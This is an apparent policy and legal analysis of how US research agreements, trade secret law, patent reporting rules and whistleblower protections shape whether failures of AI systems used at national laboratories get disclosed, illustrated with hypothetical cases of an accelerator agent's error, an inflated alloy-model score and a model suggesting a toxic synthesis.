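NIST seems to have relaxed its position on national security work. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an unofficial summary of the Federal Register notice, describes separate research groups for such work. Members may join these groups only at NIST's discretion and under additional security rules. NIST planned to settle the requirements for classified work after the launch. It is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, where members will share ways of measuring AI systems' abilities in those fields.

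The consortium is better suited to sharing problems with tests than problems with products. According to the fixed statement, NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. The engineer who found the overlap between the training and test alloys could contribute a method for detecting such overlaps, which might benefit hundreds of organisations. But the consortium would be an unlikely place to reveal that a particular company's model had scored 71 per cent.

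### Paying for secrecy at user facilities

Non-proprietary users of a laboratory's instruments pay nothing for instrument time because they plan to publish, and they give the government broad rights in their data. Proprietary users pay the full cost and can take their results away, but the department's standard proprietary agreement still requires them to give the laboratory any information its staff need for their own health and safety.

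Neither arrangement guarantees that a failure will become public. A non-proprietary user can publish the successful runs and never report the failed ones. But a proprietary user has to decide in advance whether secrecy is worth paying for, while a CRADA partner can see a result first and then protect it without paying.

A company could also use both arrangements. It might test its accelerator agent on a laboratory's supercomputer as a paying user, keep the failed runs to itself, and later bring the finished agent into a Genesis Mission project. The accelerator's operators might never learn of the tests, even though they ran on the laboratory's own machines.

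### Who may hear about the three cases

The accelerator operator has more freedom to report the near miss than a secrecy marking might suggest. The contractor employs the operator and decides whether to mark the operator's notes. If it does not, the bridge agreement allows either side to share them with anyone, subject to the possible two-year restriction. The first company might claim that its agent generated the automatic log and mark the log as protected. Even then, the standard notice allows disclosure in confidence to the contractor that runs another Energy Department laboratory, so the secrecy terms do not prevent the most useful warning. Under NETL's wording, the department would first have to request the information on the other laboratory's behalf.

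If the agent's next user were a foreign laboratory, the company would need the department's approval to share non-public data with it during the funding agreement and for two years afterwards. The rule does not stop the company from releasing the data to everyone under a free public licence. The company could therefore need more permission to warn the laboratory privately than to publish the warning.

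Because the second company generated the data, it may tell the department or the public that its alloy model really scored 71 per cent. It can also mark that corrected score as protected. The 93 per cent score appears to demonstrate an achievement, so the company may not protect it. Only the incorrect score would then be public.

The department could argue that 71 per cent still demonstrates progress towards the 90 per cent target, and that the company therefore cannot protect the figure. That argument would be plausible if earlier models had scored 60 per cent, but not if they had scored 75. Even without that argument, the department could reject the milestone and announce that the published score was unreliable, as long as it did not reveal the protected data. Scientists at national laboratories could learn the true figure in confidence, but university scientists using the model generally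 could not unless the company agreed.

The company would have difficulty keeping the problem from those scientists if it released the model properly, because the sample requires each released model to have a model card, a short document describing its limitations, known risks and evaluation results. A card that gave only the 93 per cent score would be misleading. The engineer could also report the problem if the company stayed silent, because the sample protects employees' communications with Congress and their reports to federal investigators.

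The chemist may tell the department about the toxic synthesis, and probably CAISI as well, since the standard notice does not restrict disclosure within the federal government. Telling the first company could be harder, even though its model produced the answer. Under the sample data use agreement, the parties may not give each other export-controlled or classified data without explicit written authorisation, and a practical route to a toxic agent might be either. The chemist could safely report that the model had given dangerous advice and leave out the chemistry until the laboratory's security staff had reviewed it.

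The second company needs to know what kind of question to test its own model with, but it is a third party, so the laboratory could not pass on the exchange without permission if the first company had marked it as protected. If nobody had marked it, the bridge agreement would let the laboratory share the method with anyone, which would be much worse.

Commercial secrecy is a poor way to contain such a finding. Neither partner intends to sell the toxic agent, so the method may not qualify as confidential business information. If it does, the protection normally ends after five years, though the synthesis will still be just as dangerous. The sample data use agreement then lets the parties release artifacts unless an export or safety restriction applies, so the method would stay secret only if somebody had recognised the danger and imposed one.

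## Trade secrets in what does not work

Much of what a company knows about its AI system's failures comes from its own earlier work, outside any agreement with a laboratory. A company that wants to keep this knowledge to itself will usually call it a trade secret. The CRADA statute protects a company's trade secrets without a time limit, so it matters whether a record of what did not work can qualify as one.

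### The legal test

Most US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. Under the act, information is a trade secret only if it has actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Its holder must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 uses almost the same test and lets owners sue in federal court if the secret relates to interstate or foreign commerce.

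A trade secret gives its owner weaker rights than a patent. Anyone may use information they discover independently or learn by taking apart a product they bought. The owner has a claim only for misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret improperly, for instance by theft or bribery, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence.

### Negative know-how

Lawyers call knowledge of what does not work negative know-how. The Uniform Act's definition of a trade secret covers it, according to the official comment, because the results of "lengthy and expensive research" proving that a process will not work could be very valuable to a competitor. Giri, Pastor and Freed point out in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* that anyone who already knows which approaches fail can avoid paying to explore them.

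In a hypothetical case, there are three ways to train a model that predicts cracks in alloys. Each costs $2 million to try, and only one works. A company with no advance knowledge needs two attempts on average and spends $4 million. If it learns beforehand that one of the three fails, it needs 1.5 attempts on average and spends $3 million, so knowing about that failure is worth $1 million.

Courts have cautiously supported the idea. In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek Inc*, Judge Gee (1986) considered a dispute over furnaces that recover tungsten carbide from scrap metal. Metallurgical had bought a furnace that worked badly and improved it by trial and error, for example by replacing one large crucible with several small ones. A representative of the manufacturer later helped found another company, which built a furnace with the same changes for a different customer. The trial judge ended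 the case before the jury could decide it, partly on the ground that the law does not protect negative know-how.

The appeals court ordered a new trial of the claim against the former representative. Gee found the distinction between positive and negative knowledge "unintelligible" in that case, because using several crucibles follows from learning not to use one. But the court declined to rule that the distinction could never matter. Metallurgical's failures had led to a working furnace, so the decision offers less support for protecting knowledge of a failure that produced no working result.

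The lawyer Charles Tait Graves called negative trade secrets perhaps the strangest theory in trade secret law, because an employee who changes jobs can be liable for not repeating a former employer's mistakes (*The Law of Negative Knowledge*, Texas Intellectual Property Law Journal, 2007). One of Uber's lawyers similarly complained, after a lawsuit over self-driving cars, that the law forced employees to feign amnesia. The columnist who reported this complaint in IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) had defended negative trade secrets, because a competitor that knows about failed experiments can catch up without the same effort, investment and risk.

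Oddly, this theory means that a second laboratory arguably uses the first company's secret if it hears about the accelerator agent's error and avoids repeating it by keeping a person in charge of the magnets. A court might not go that far. In *Hurst v. Hughes Tool Co.* (1981), the same appeals court found that a company had not really used information only about what not to do. But whoever gave the warning could still be liable, because disclosing a secret in breach of confidence is itself a wrong.

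### Can a company forbid disclosure of a failure?

A company that wants to stop a laboratory from disclosing a failure could argue as follows:

1. The record of the failure would be valuable to rivals.
2. The company has kept the record secret.
3. The record is therefore a trade secret.
4. The company may therefore forbid the laboratory to disclose the failure.

The value to rivals depends on the kind of failure. A log of a training method that did not work could save a rival money. The alloy model's true score of 71 per cent would save a rival very little, and the second company would want to hide it mainly because the Department of Energy is about to pay for a model that scores 90. The Uniform Act's wording does not clearly exclude the value of hiding a defect from a customer, since a customer who learns of the defect can also profit by refusing to pay. The company could also argue that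 rivals would use the score to win its customers.

The law professor Camilla Hrdy has suggested that only competitive value, not the value of protecting a reputation, should count toward trade secret status. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, doubt that courts could apply this rule to technical information, because the same facts may be both competitively important and embarrassing. Even the slightest competitive value is enough, according to IPWatchdog's practitioner article *Failure is success if we learn from it* (2017).

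Courts have recently looked more closely at what counts as confidential under FOIA, whose definition also applies to CRADAs. As Buccafusco and colleagues recount, a federal court in 2021 refused to treat customers' complaints about the effects of Juul's e-cigarettes as "commercial" information merely because they related to commerce. A complaint that an AI model gives wrong answers looks similar. But in 2019 the Supreme Court had made another part of the test easier for companies to meet by dropping the requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A failure record that is not a trade secret may therefore still be confidential if it is commercial and the company keeps it private.

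A company can share the record with some outsiders and still claim it as a secret. Metallurgical had revealed its improvements to another furnace manufacturer and a European licensee, but the court thought a jury could still find the improvements secret because the disclosures were limited and served the company's business. An AI company does not lose its secret just by showing a log to its partner laboratory, though leaving the log where several rivals can read it, without marking it confidential, is much riskier. *Severed Knowledge* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that companies also tend to document their failures less well than their successes, which makes the failures harder to protect.

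A company can hardly claim a failure as its secret if it does not know about the failure, as with the accelerator agent's error. The operator discovered that error by watching the laboratory's own equipment, and independent discovery is a proper means of learning a secret. The discovery would not be misappropriation even if the company had already seen the same error elsewhere and hidden it. Several people can hold the same trade secret, so the laboratory might also have a trade secret in the error. The company would have a better case if the operator had found the error by reading the company's confidential documents.

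A failure that any customer can reproduce is also a weak candidate for trade secret protection. If the first company sells the chemist's model to the public, other customers may ask it the same question and see the same failure. But finding that question could take months, and under the official comment, information can remain secret when working it out from a product is lengthy and expensive.

How much of the record the laboratory would disclose also matters. A warning that the agent sent a current setting ten times too high reveals almost nothing about how the company built the agent. The full log might contain instructions and code that a rival could copy, so the laboratory could give the warning and withhold the log. Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that some newer secrecy claims cover information that is not a trade secret, and a claim over the bare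 fact of a malfunction could well be one of them. With a research dead end, however, even a warning would disclose the secret, which is that the method failed.

The company can use a trade secret to forbid disclosure only if it shows that the laboratory acquired the secret improperly or owed the company a duty of confidence. Between partners, that duty usually comes from a contract, which may also restrict information that is not a trade secret. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, an injunction should last only long enough to remove the head start gained through misappropriation. For example, it could last a month if a competent tester would have found the failure in that time.

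The company's argument is strongest for research dead ends and weakest for malfunctions that the laboratory observes itself. But a court may struggle to tell what a particular record contains. Buccafusco and colleagues describe a paradox in which somebody has to examine a secret to learn whether it hides harm, but judges and agencies often lack the resources, and showing it to outsiders who could do the work may destroy the secret. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two crashes. A passengers' group asked for the documents that the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on when it cleared the aircraft to fly again, and lost in court in 2023.

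Buccafusco and colleagues also consider charging companies for secrecy. They expect this to fail because hiding evidence of wrongdoing is worth at least as much to a company as hiding a useful invention. Their reasoning suggests that the price of proprietary time at a user facility will do little to stop companies from hiding failures. They favour limits on secrecy in particular settings. Lyndon makes a compatible argument about pollution in *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation*. She argues that regulators should not simply adopt ordinary trade secret practice, because others need knowledge of a technology's harms to identify them.

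### Whistleblower immunity

Federal law lets individuals show even a genuine trade secret to certain people. Before 2016, they had to rely on a public policy exception that judges applied case by case. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), an employer could sue an employee who gave confidential information only to the government, and most potential whistleblowers did not know about the exception. Theranos, a company whose blood tests did not work as it claimed, took advantage of this uncertainty. *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal* (2021) describes how the company aggressively enforced confidentiality agreements against staff whose legal protections were "neither readily accessible nor certain".

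*Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposed a clearer rule that would let people report illegal activity by disclosing secrets under seal to a trusted intermediary. Congress had already used an earlier draft when it wrote an immunity into the Defend Trade Secrets Act, now section 1833(b) of Title 18. Individuals are not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* (Wallerstein, 2021) identifies that phrase as the key condition. The immunity also covers court filings under seal. If an employer omits notice of the immunity from an employee's confidentiality agreement, it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees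 from that employee under the federal act.

Buccafusco and colleagues note that the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or researchers. It probably does not cover a warning to most national laboratory scientists either, because they are not government officials. The immunity belongs to individuals, so a company or an operating contractor cannot use it to justify its own disclosure. It also refers only to trade secret law, so an employer may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

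Courts have done little to fill these gaps. *Second Shot at Anti-SLAPP Motion Fails in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2017) reports that, in a beer company's suit against a former employee, a federal court refused to hold confidentiality agreements unenforceable on public policy grounds. The court also read California's whistleblower protection as covering only people who report suspected illegality to a government agency.

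### Whistleblower clauses in the contracts

Article 8.11 of the Department of Energy's sample milestone agreement covers more kinds of problem. It bans some confidentiality agreements and requires a company to include standard whistleblower wording in any it uses for the project. Narrower terms apply to intelligence work.

| Protection | What the report may concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
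| Section 1833(b) | A suspected violation of law | Government officials and attorneys, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| Article 8.11, ban on restrictive agreements | Waste, fraud or abuse | Federal investigators and law enforcement with authority to receive it |
| Article 8.11, standard wording | A violation of law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | An inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel |
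| Article 8.11, intelligence work | A substantial violation of law | Congress, the Justice Department or an authorised agency official |

The standard wording only preserves existing rights, including the right to communicate with Congress, so an employee still needs a statute that protects the particular report. For staff of a laboratory's operating contractor, that statute may be section 4712 of Title 41, which forbids federal contractors and grant recipients from punishing employees for reporting similar problems. A company engineer working under an other transaction agreement may not have the same protection, because the agreement is neither a procurement contract nor a grant.

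The 2023 template for the NIST consortium has a whistleblower clause too, in article 4.3, though the current wording may differ.

### The lawful near miss

All these protections suit some failures much better than others. Suppose an engineer at the first company knows from an earlier customer that the accelerator agent sometimes multiplies a setting by ten, and wants to warn the laboratory. Nobody has broken a law or wasted public money, and an error that sets a small accelerator back four minutes is hardly a substantial danger to the public. The people who need the warning are also not government officials. The engineer therefore has no clear protection if the company treats the information as secret, even though the warning could prevent an accident.

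An inflated score that results from an honest mistake is not fraud. If the company knowingly uses that score to claim the milestone payment, that may be fraud, and the alloy engineer could then report it in confidence to the department's inspector general. The engineer may have the least protection in the nine days before the claim, when correcting the score would do the most good.

In the chemist's case, the model's ability to help with a toxic synthesis is probably not a violation of law, so section 1833(b) may not apply. That ability is much easier to describe as a substantial and specific danger to public health, which the standard wording in Article 8.11 mentions.

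### OpenAI's exit agreements and the federal bill

AI company staff have also faced restrictions that went well beyond trade secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. In June current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

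Some states have since passed laws that protect certain AI company staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

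The bill would help the chemist if the company ignored the finding, but probably not the engineer who wanted to warn the laboratory about the accelerator agent. A contract could do more. *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (Ferzacca, 2020) proposes that competitors agree to share negative knowledge, which would require no change in trade secret law. Partners on a shared platform could likewise agree that anyone may tell the other users that a system failed, under what conditions, and how to avoid a repeat, while code and full logs stay confidential. They would need an exception for findings such as the toxic synthesis, where disclosing the conditions of the failure would be dangerous.

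## Invention reports and licence terms

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a company that makes an invention under a federally funded research contract must report it to the funding agency, and can lose its rights to the invention if it does not. This is a useful comparison for a duty to report AI failures because it rewards companies for reporting as well as punishing them for silence. The licences that follow an invention also affect who loses money when somebody reports that the technology does not work.

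### From invention to patent

A subject invention is anything potentially patentable that a contractor "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" in the funded work. Reducing an invention to practice means making it work. An invention that a company thought of years ago is still a subject invention if the company first gets it working in a Genesis Mission project.

The act itself does not cover large companies or other transaction agreements. But the Department of Energy includes a version of the standard Bayh-Dole patent clause in its sample agreement, so the duty applies by contract. Under the fuller of the two versions on offer, it works as follows:

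1. An employee who makes an invention describes it in writing to the company's patent staff. The company must have written agreements that oblige its technical employees to do this promptly.
2. Within two months, the company sends the department a report that names the inventors and explains what the invention is for and how it works.
3. Within two years of that report, the company decides whether to keep title, meaning ownership. The department can shorten this period if a publication or sale has started the clock on patent protection.
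4. The company applies for a patent within a year of choosing to keep title, or sooner if patent law requires it.

The government receives a free licence to use the invention. If the company reports late, the department may demand title, and the clause sets no deadline for the demand. A company that loses title usually keeps a free licence of its own, but not if it lost title because it failed to report in time, so it could then need permission to use its own invention.

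The two-month period begins only when the inventor's description reaches the patent staff, so it may never begin for an invention that nobody writes down. A duty to report failures could easily have the same weakness.

### The Campbell Plastics case

Judge Clevenger (2004), in *Campbell Plastics Engineering & Mfg., Inc. v. Brownlee*, considered how strictly the government may enforce these rules. Campbell Plastics, a small company, had a contract to develop parts of a protective mask for the US Army. The contract required it to report inventions on a particular form at least once a year. The company submitted the form three times between 1992 and 1994 without disclosing an invention.

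Over the same period, Campbell Plastics sent the Army drawings, progress reports and two sample masks that showed how it was joining the parts by sonic welding. By June 1997, the Army's own staff had written a report that described the invention well enough for others to make it. Campbell Plastics explained the method to a patent lawyer that August, which gave it until October to report the invention to the Army. It applied for a patent in October but didn't notify the Army until April 1999, after the patent had issued. The Army demanded title to the invention and won the dispute that followed.

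The court thought it debatable whether the scattered documents added up to a full description, but it ruled against the company because, without a single form, the government could never be sure which documents were part of a disclosure, and the right officials might not see them. Clevenger noted that the form had no room for the technical detail the contract required.

The penalty was also harsh. After an earlier ruling in the case, the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out that the delay had not obviously harmed the Army, which received its full licence when the patent issued. The Army could have chosen not to take title.

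Records of AI failures are likely to be as scattered as records of inventions, among logs, test results and progress reports. A single form would help, because an agency may otherwise receive evidence of a failure without anyone there realising it. But strictly enforcing use of the form suits inventions better than failures, because a company that lost money for warning the agency by email instead might be slower to warn it next time.

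### Invention certificates and payment

The Genesis Mission sample adds a more immediate sanction. Under its milestone version, the department withholds payment until a company has reported each subject invention and signed an invention certificate. The certificate lists all subject inventions or states that there are none, and it covers subcontractors at every level. The data and model milestones also require the certificate. To be paid, the company therefore has to ask its staff and subcontractors about inventions at regular intervals. Knowingly signing a false certificate to obtain payment could expose the company to damages under the False Claims Act.

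The simplified patent clause relies even more on payment. For inventions made before a payment request, the request replaces the two-month deadline. But this version covers only inventions that an inventor has described in enough detail for a patent attorney to draft an application.

The sample has no such certificate for failures. A company must report serious problems when they arise but never has to sign a statement that it knows of none. The second company could submit a perfect invention certificate with its claim for the alloy model without anyone asking it directly whether it knew of a fault in the 93 per cent score.

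The department could ask at the same point for a list of known material failures, or a signed statement that there are none. To hide a known failure, an employee would then have to sign a false statement, which many would refuse to do. A requirement limited to known failures could still discourage testing, as any duty to disclose can, so it would work better if the company also had to list the tests it had run.

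### How well contractors comply

Contractors have not always reported their inventions, even though they risk losing title to them. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit agency was then called, examined more than 2,000 patents issued in 1997. It concluded in 1999 that contractors were not complying fully and that the government's records of its licences were incomplete, inconsistent and missing some inventions.

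In 2020 Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns for access to medicines, searched more than 100 patents assigned to the vaccine maker Moderna. It found that none acknowledged government support, although the defence research agency DARPA had funded work at the company. This does not prove a breach, because the work DARPA funded may not have led to any of those patents.

Neither review gives a reliable compliance rate, because nobody knows how many unreported inventions were never patented. But both were possible only because patents are public and outsiders could compare them with other records. Auditors looking for unreported AI failures would have no similar register to start from.

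### Utilisation reports and march-in rights

Once a company owns a subject invention, the department may ask up to once a year how the company is using it. These utilisation reports cover the stage of development, the first commercial sale, royalties and other data that the department "may reasonably specify". That wording arguably allows the department to ask how often an AI invention has failed in commercial use. However, the department may not share the answers with anyone outside the government, including other developers, without the company's permission.

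The government also has a march-in right, which lets it require the owner to license the invention to somebody else, or grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. It can use this right if, for example, the owner has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into use, or a licence is necessary to meet health or safety needs that the owner is not reasonably satisfying. If the first company patented a device that blocked dangerous magnet settings and refused to let rivals use it, the department could consider marching in on safety grounds. It would not need to do so for its own laboratories, because its free licence already covers use on the government's behalf.

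March-in would not reveal a hidden failure, because it gives another company permission to use a patented invention but no right to the owner's test results or unpatented know-how. Agencies have also been reluctant to use it, and none did in the act's first four decades. In 2010 patients with Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to march in during a shortage of the drug Fabrazyme. The manufacturer had found a virus in its plant. NIH refused, partly because no other company could have won approval for a substitute soon enough to help.

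### Can a failure be an invention?

The standard patent clause defines an invention as "any invention or discovery" that is or may be patentable. US patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. Neither the accelerator agent's tenfold error nor the alloy model's true score of 71 per cent fits any of these categories, so neither counts as an invention under the clause, even though the word "discovery" sounds broad enough to include finding that an AI agent makes mistakes.

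A new way of detecting or preventing a failure may be an invention that the contractor must report. Suppose the laboratory's engineers build a device that compares each magnet setting with a physical model of the particle beam and blocks any setting that makes no sense. The device could well be patentable. A simple upper limit on the current would hardly be new, and software that merely compares numbers might fall under the courts' rule against patents on abstract ideas. Since the duty to report covers anything that *may* be patentable, a careful contractor would report a doubtful case.

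A report on the device would also reveal the failure, because it has to explain what the invention is for. Under the bridge agreement, the laboratory's contractor and the company must disclose their subject inventions to each other within two months. The first company would therefore learn about its agent's errors from the laboratory's invention report. The agreement contains no matching duty to disclose the errors themselves, so the company has a clearer right to hear about a failure that led to an invention than about one that nobody has solved.

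Inventing a fix for a failure can also delay publication of the failure itself. Publishing an invention starts a one-year limit on applying for a US patent, and in many other countries it can rule out a patent immediately. A company working on a fix therefore has reason to keep it private until it has applied for a patent. The department's public database also leaves out reports that the company has marked as containing patentable material. The failure may still become public later, because patent applications are normally published after 18 months.

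A new chemical process can be patentable, but a US patent needs a human inventor, and the model may have supplied the whole idea for the chemist's finding. If the chemist had contributed enough to count as an inventor, the bridge agreement would require the contractor to give the AI company a description of a practical route to a toxic agent. The Patent Office arranges secrecy screening of applications, as it did for Campbell Plastics's gas mask, but only after someone has applied. A rule written to spread useful inventions needs an exception for methods like this one.

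### Why inventions are easier to report

The table compares the two kinds of report under the fuller patent clause and the milestone version of the sample.

| | Invention | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Two months after the inventor's description reaches the patent staff | As soon as possible, if the problem materially impairs the project |
| Signed statement before payment | A full list, or "none" | None |
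| Reward for reporting | The right to keep the invention | No specific reward |
| Penalty for silence | Possible loss of the invention, withheld payment | Withheld payment, possible termination |
| What may expose silence | A published patent | An accident, an audit, a user or a member of staff |

The last row probably matters most. To profit from a patent, a company has to describe its invention in public, where the agency can see it. Campbell Plastics had to reveal its welding method to obtain the patent that it then lost. But a company does best when its failures stay hidden. The Bayh-Dole duty probably works less well for inventions that a company can exploit in secret, such as a better way of training a model, because they are more like failures in this respect.

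The individual who reports an invention can also gain from it, because the clause requires a nonprofit company or contractor to share royalties with the inventor. An accelerator operator who reports a near miss has to complete paperwork but receives no reward.

The department could copy the form and the certificate fairly easily. The reward is harder to copy because a failure, unlike an invention, gives the company nothing to own. A contract would have to create a benefit for the company that reports a failure, such as extra time to complete a milestone.

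### Royalties, exclusivity and indemnities

Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory licenses its magnet device to a manufacturer for 5 per cent of sales. The manufacturer's annual sales are $20 million, so the laboratory receives $1 million a year. If the laboratory publishes a test in which the device fails, and sales halve, it loses $500,000 a year. The royalty therefore gives the laboratory, which is best placed to test the device, a financial interest in good results. A fixed annual fee would protect the laboratory's income, at least until the licence came up for renewal, and the manufacturer would bear the loss.

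Exclusivity affects how many people can notice a failure. The bridge agreement records that the contractor has offered the company an option to negotiate an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to any subject invention the contractor makes. If the company obtains such a licence, no competitor can use the invention in that field and find its faults independently. Exclusivity would be worse for an invention that detects failures, because it could leave every other laboratory's supplier without the detector. The NIST consortium avoids this problem by giving its members' inventions to the public.

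Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, can encourage disclosure. Under the bridge agreement, the company must indemnify the government and the contractor if a product derived from the joint work injures someone or damages property, so it has reason to look for faults before it sells the product. The indemnity doesn't cover liability that results from the contractor's own negligence or omissions. A contractor that knew the agent could multiply settings by ten and said nothing might lose its protection, which gives it a reason to warn the company but less reason to warn anyone else.

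The sample also shows how to attach a duty to a technology permanently. Products that use a subject invention must be made substantially in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. The company may license or transfer the invention only to those who accept the same condition, and every later licence must repeat it. A company that breaches the condition can lose all its subject inventions under the agreement, while one that reports an invention late risks losing only that invention. The department has so far used this method only to protect American manufacturing, but it could write a duty to report dangerous failures into licences in the same way, which would bind even companies that had never dealt with the department.

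### OpenAI's licence to Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is an example of a licence that depended on one party's announcement about its own model. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

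OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, according to an OpenAI web page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* describes the clause as a way to prevent Microsoft from misusing the technology. But the clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so (Fortune, 2025).

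In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test. Willison cites a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Heise describes the test as requiring a model to actually generate the profit. Forecast profit is much easier to dispute than profit recorded in accounts. On either reading the test measured profit, so a model could have become able to help someone build a weapon long before it met the test.

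The companies revised the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. If it came before 2030, it would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the revenue share at roughly 20 per cent and noted that the panel's procedure and definition of AGI were unclear.

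If OpenAI's revenue were, hypothetically, $30 billion a year, a 20 per cent share would be worth $6 billion. OpenAI still had a reason to exaggerate its models' abilities, and Microsoft had a reason to play them down, so it made sense to give the decision to a panel. But the panel's announced role was to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it offered no check if OpenAI preferred to keep quiet about a capability.

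In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended their agreement again. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The revenue share continues through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause has been removed, and The Decoder also reports its removal. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel.

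Under the April terms, OpenAI should neither gain nor lose revenue-share payments by announcing what its models can do. This removes one reason to misrepresent their abilities, but the published terms don't require OpenAI to announce anything.

A licence between an AI company and a national laboratory could create the opposite problem. If the laboratory lost access to a model whenever somebody found a dangerous capability in it, the laboratory, as the chemist's employer, would have a reason to ignore the toxic synthesis. The parties could reduce that incentive by suspending only the dangerous use and leaving the rest of the licence, including the payments, unchanged.

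### Would stricter terms drive partners away?

One objection to a reporting duty is that companies that dislike it can take their work elsewhere. The usual evidence comes from NIH, which in 1989 began including a reasonable pricing clause in its CRADAs and exclusive licences. The clause called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public's investment in it and the public's health and safety needs. Companies objected to this control over their prices. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause in April 1995, arguing that it had driven companies away without an offsetting benefit to the public.

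NIH counted about 30 new CRADAs in 1995 and nearly 90 in 1996, which seems to support Varmus. KEI disputes the comparison because NIH began using a simpler agreement, the materials CRADA, at about the same time. Under a materials CRADA, a company mainly supplies NIH scientists with a research material such as a drug compound. KEI argues that these agreements account for much of the increase and that the number of standard CRADAs rose far less.

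KEI's objection is strong, since adding a new category would have raised the total even if the pricing clause had made no difference. The remaining increase is hard to interpret. Some companies may have waited to sign until NIH dropped the clause, which would have lowered the count before the change and raised it afterwards. CRADAs were still new in 1989, so there were few earlier years for comparison. The counts also give a major drug programme the same weight as a small exchange of materials. The episode makes it plausible that the clause deterred some partners, but does not show how many.

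A duty to report failures would also affect companies differently from the pricing clause, which threatened the profits of every successful product. The duty would burden a company most when its product failed. It might deter companies with the most to hide, but it could also drive away careful companies that fear bad publicity or lawsuits.

The value of a duty to report failures still depends heavily on how many partners leave because of it. Suppose the department has 100 AI projects, each worth $5 million to the public, and ten of them will have a serious failure. Companies report two of these failures without the duty and eight with it, and each report saves other laboratories $3 million. If no partner leaves, the six extra reports make the duty worth $18 million. Each departure costs the public a $5 million project and a small chance of a useful report, so the duty is worth having if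 it drives away three typical partners, but not if it drives away four. These figures are invented, and the answer would change if a single unreported failure could cause a disaster.

The Genesis Mission has attracted hundreds of projects even though its template includes audits, invention certificates and the strict rule on American manufacturing. This suggests that many companies will accept demanding terms to get the laboratories' data, computing power and funding. But signed agreements may be milder than the template, and the total does not include companies that declined after reading the terms. The department could learn more by asking applicants who withdraw during negotiations which clause they objected to.

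## Duties to report an incident

The Department of Energy could base a duty to report AI failures on existing requirements. Its Genesis Mission sample agreement already requires companies to report injuries, damaged equipment and security incidents, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report the most serious incidents. Most of these duties apply only after someone is hurt or something breaks, so they don't cover many failures that a person or a safeguard stopped in time.

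### The special status report

Both versions of the sample funding agreement oblige a company to send a special status report "as soon as possible" after any problem that materially impairs the project or may lead the public to question the department about it. The company must describe the expected effects and the remedy. The Department of Energy gives seven examples:

- a death, or an injury that puts somebody in hospital
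- a significant violation of an environmental permit
- an official notice of a breach of environmental, safety or health law
- an incident that causes a significant failure of a process or hazard control system
- an event likely to cause significant delay or extra cost
- damage of more than $50,000 to government-owned equipment
- any other incident that could attract a lot of media attention

None of the examples concerns the behaviour of an AI system, so a company has to report an AI failure only if its consequences match one of them. If the accelerator operator had reacted more slowly and the agent had destroyed a power supply, the company would have had to report a $60,000 loss but not necessarily a $40,000 one. The agent's mistake and the danger to the next laboratory that installs the agent would have been the same in either case.

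The media example has the odd effect that a company must report a failure it expects to reach the newspapers, but may not have to report the same failure if it can keep it quiet.

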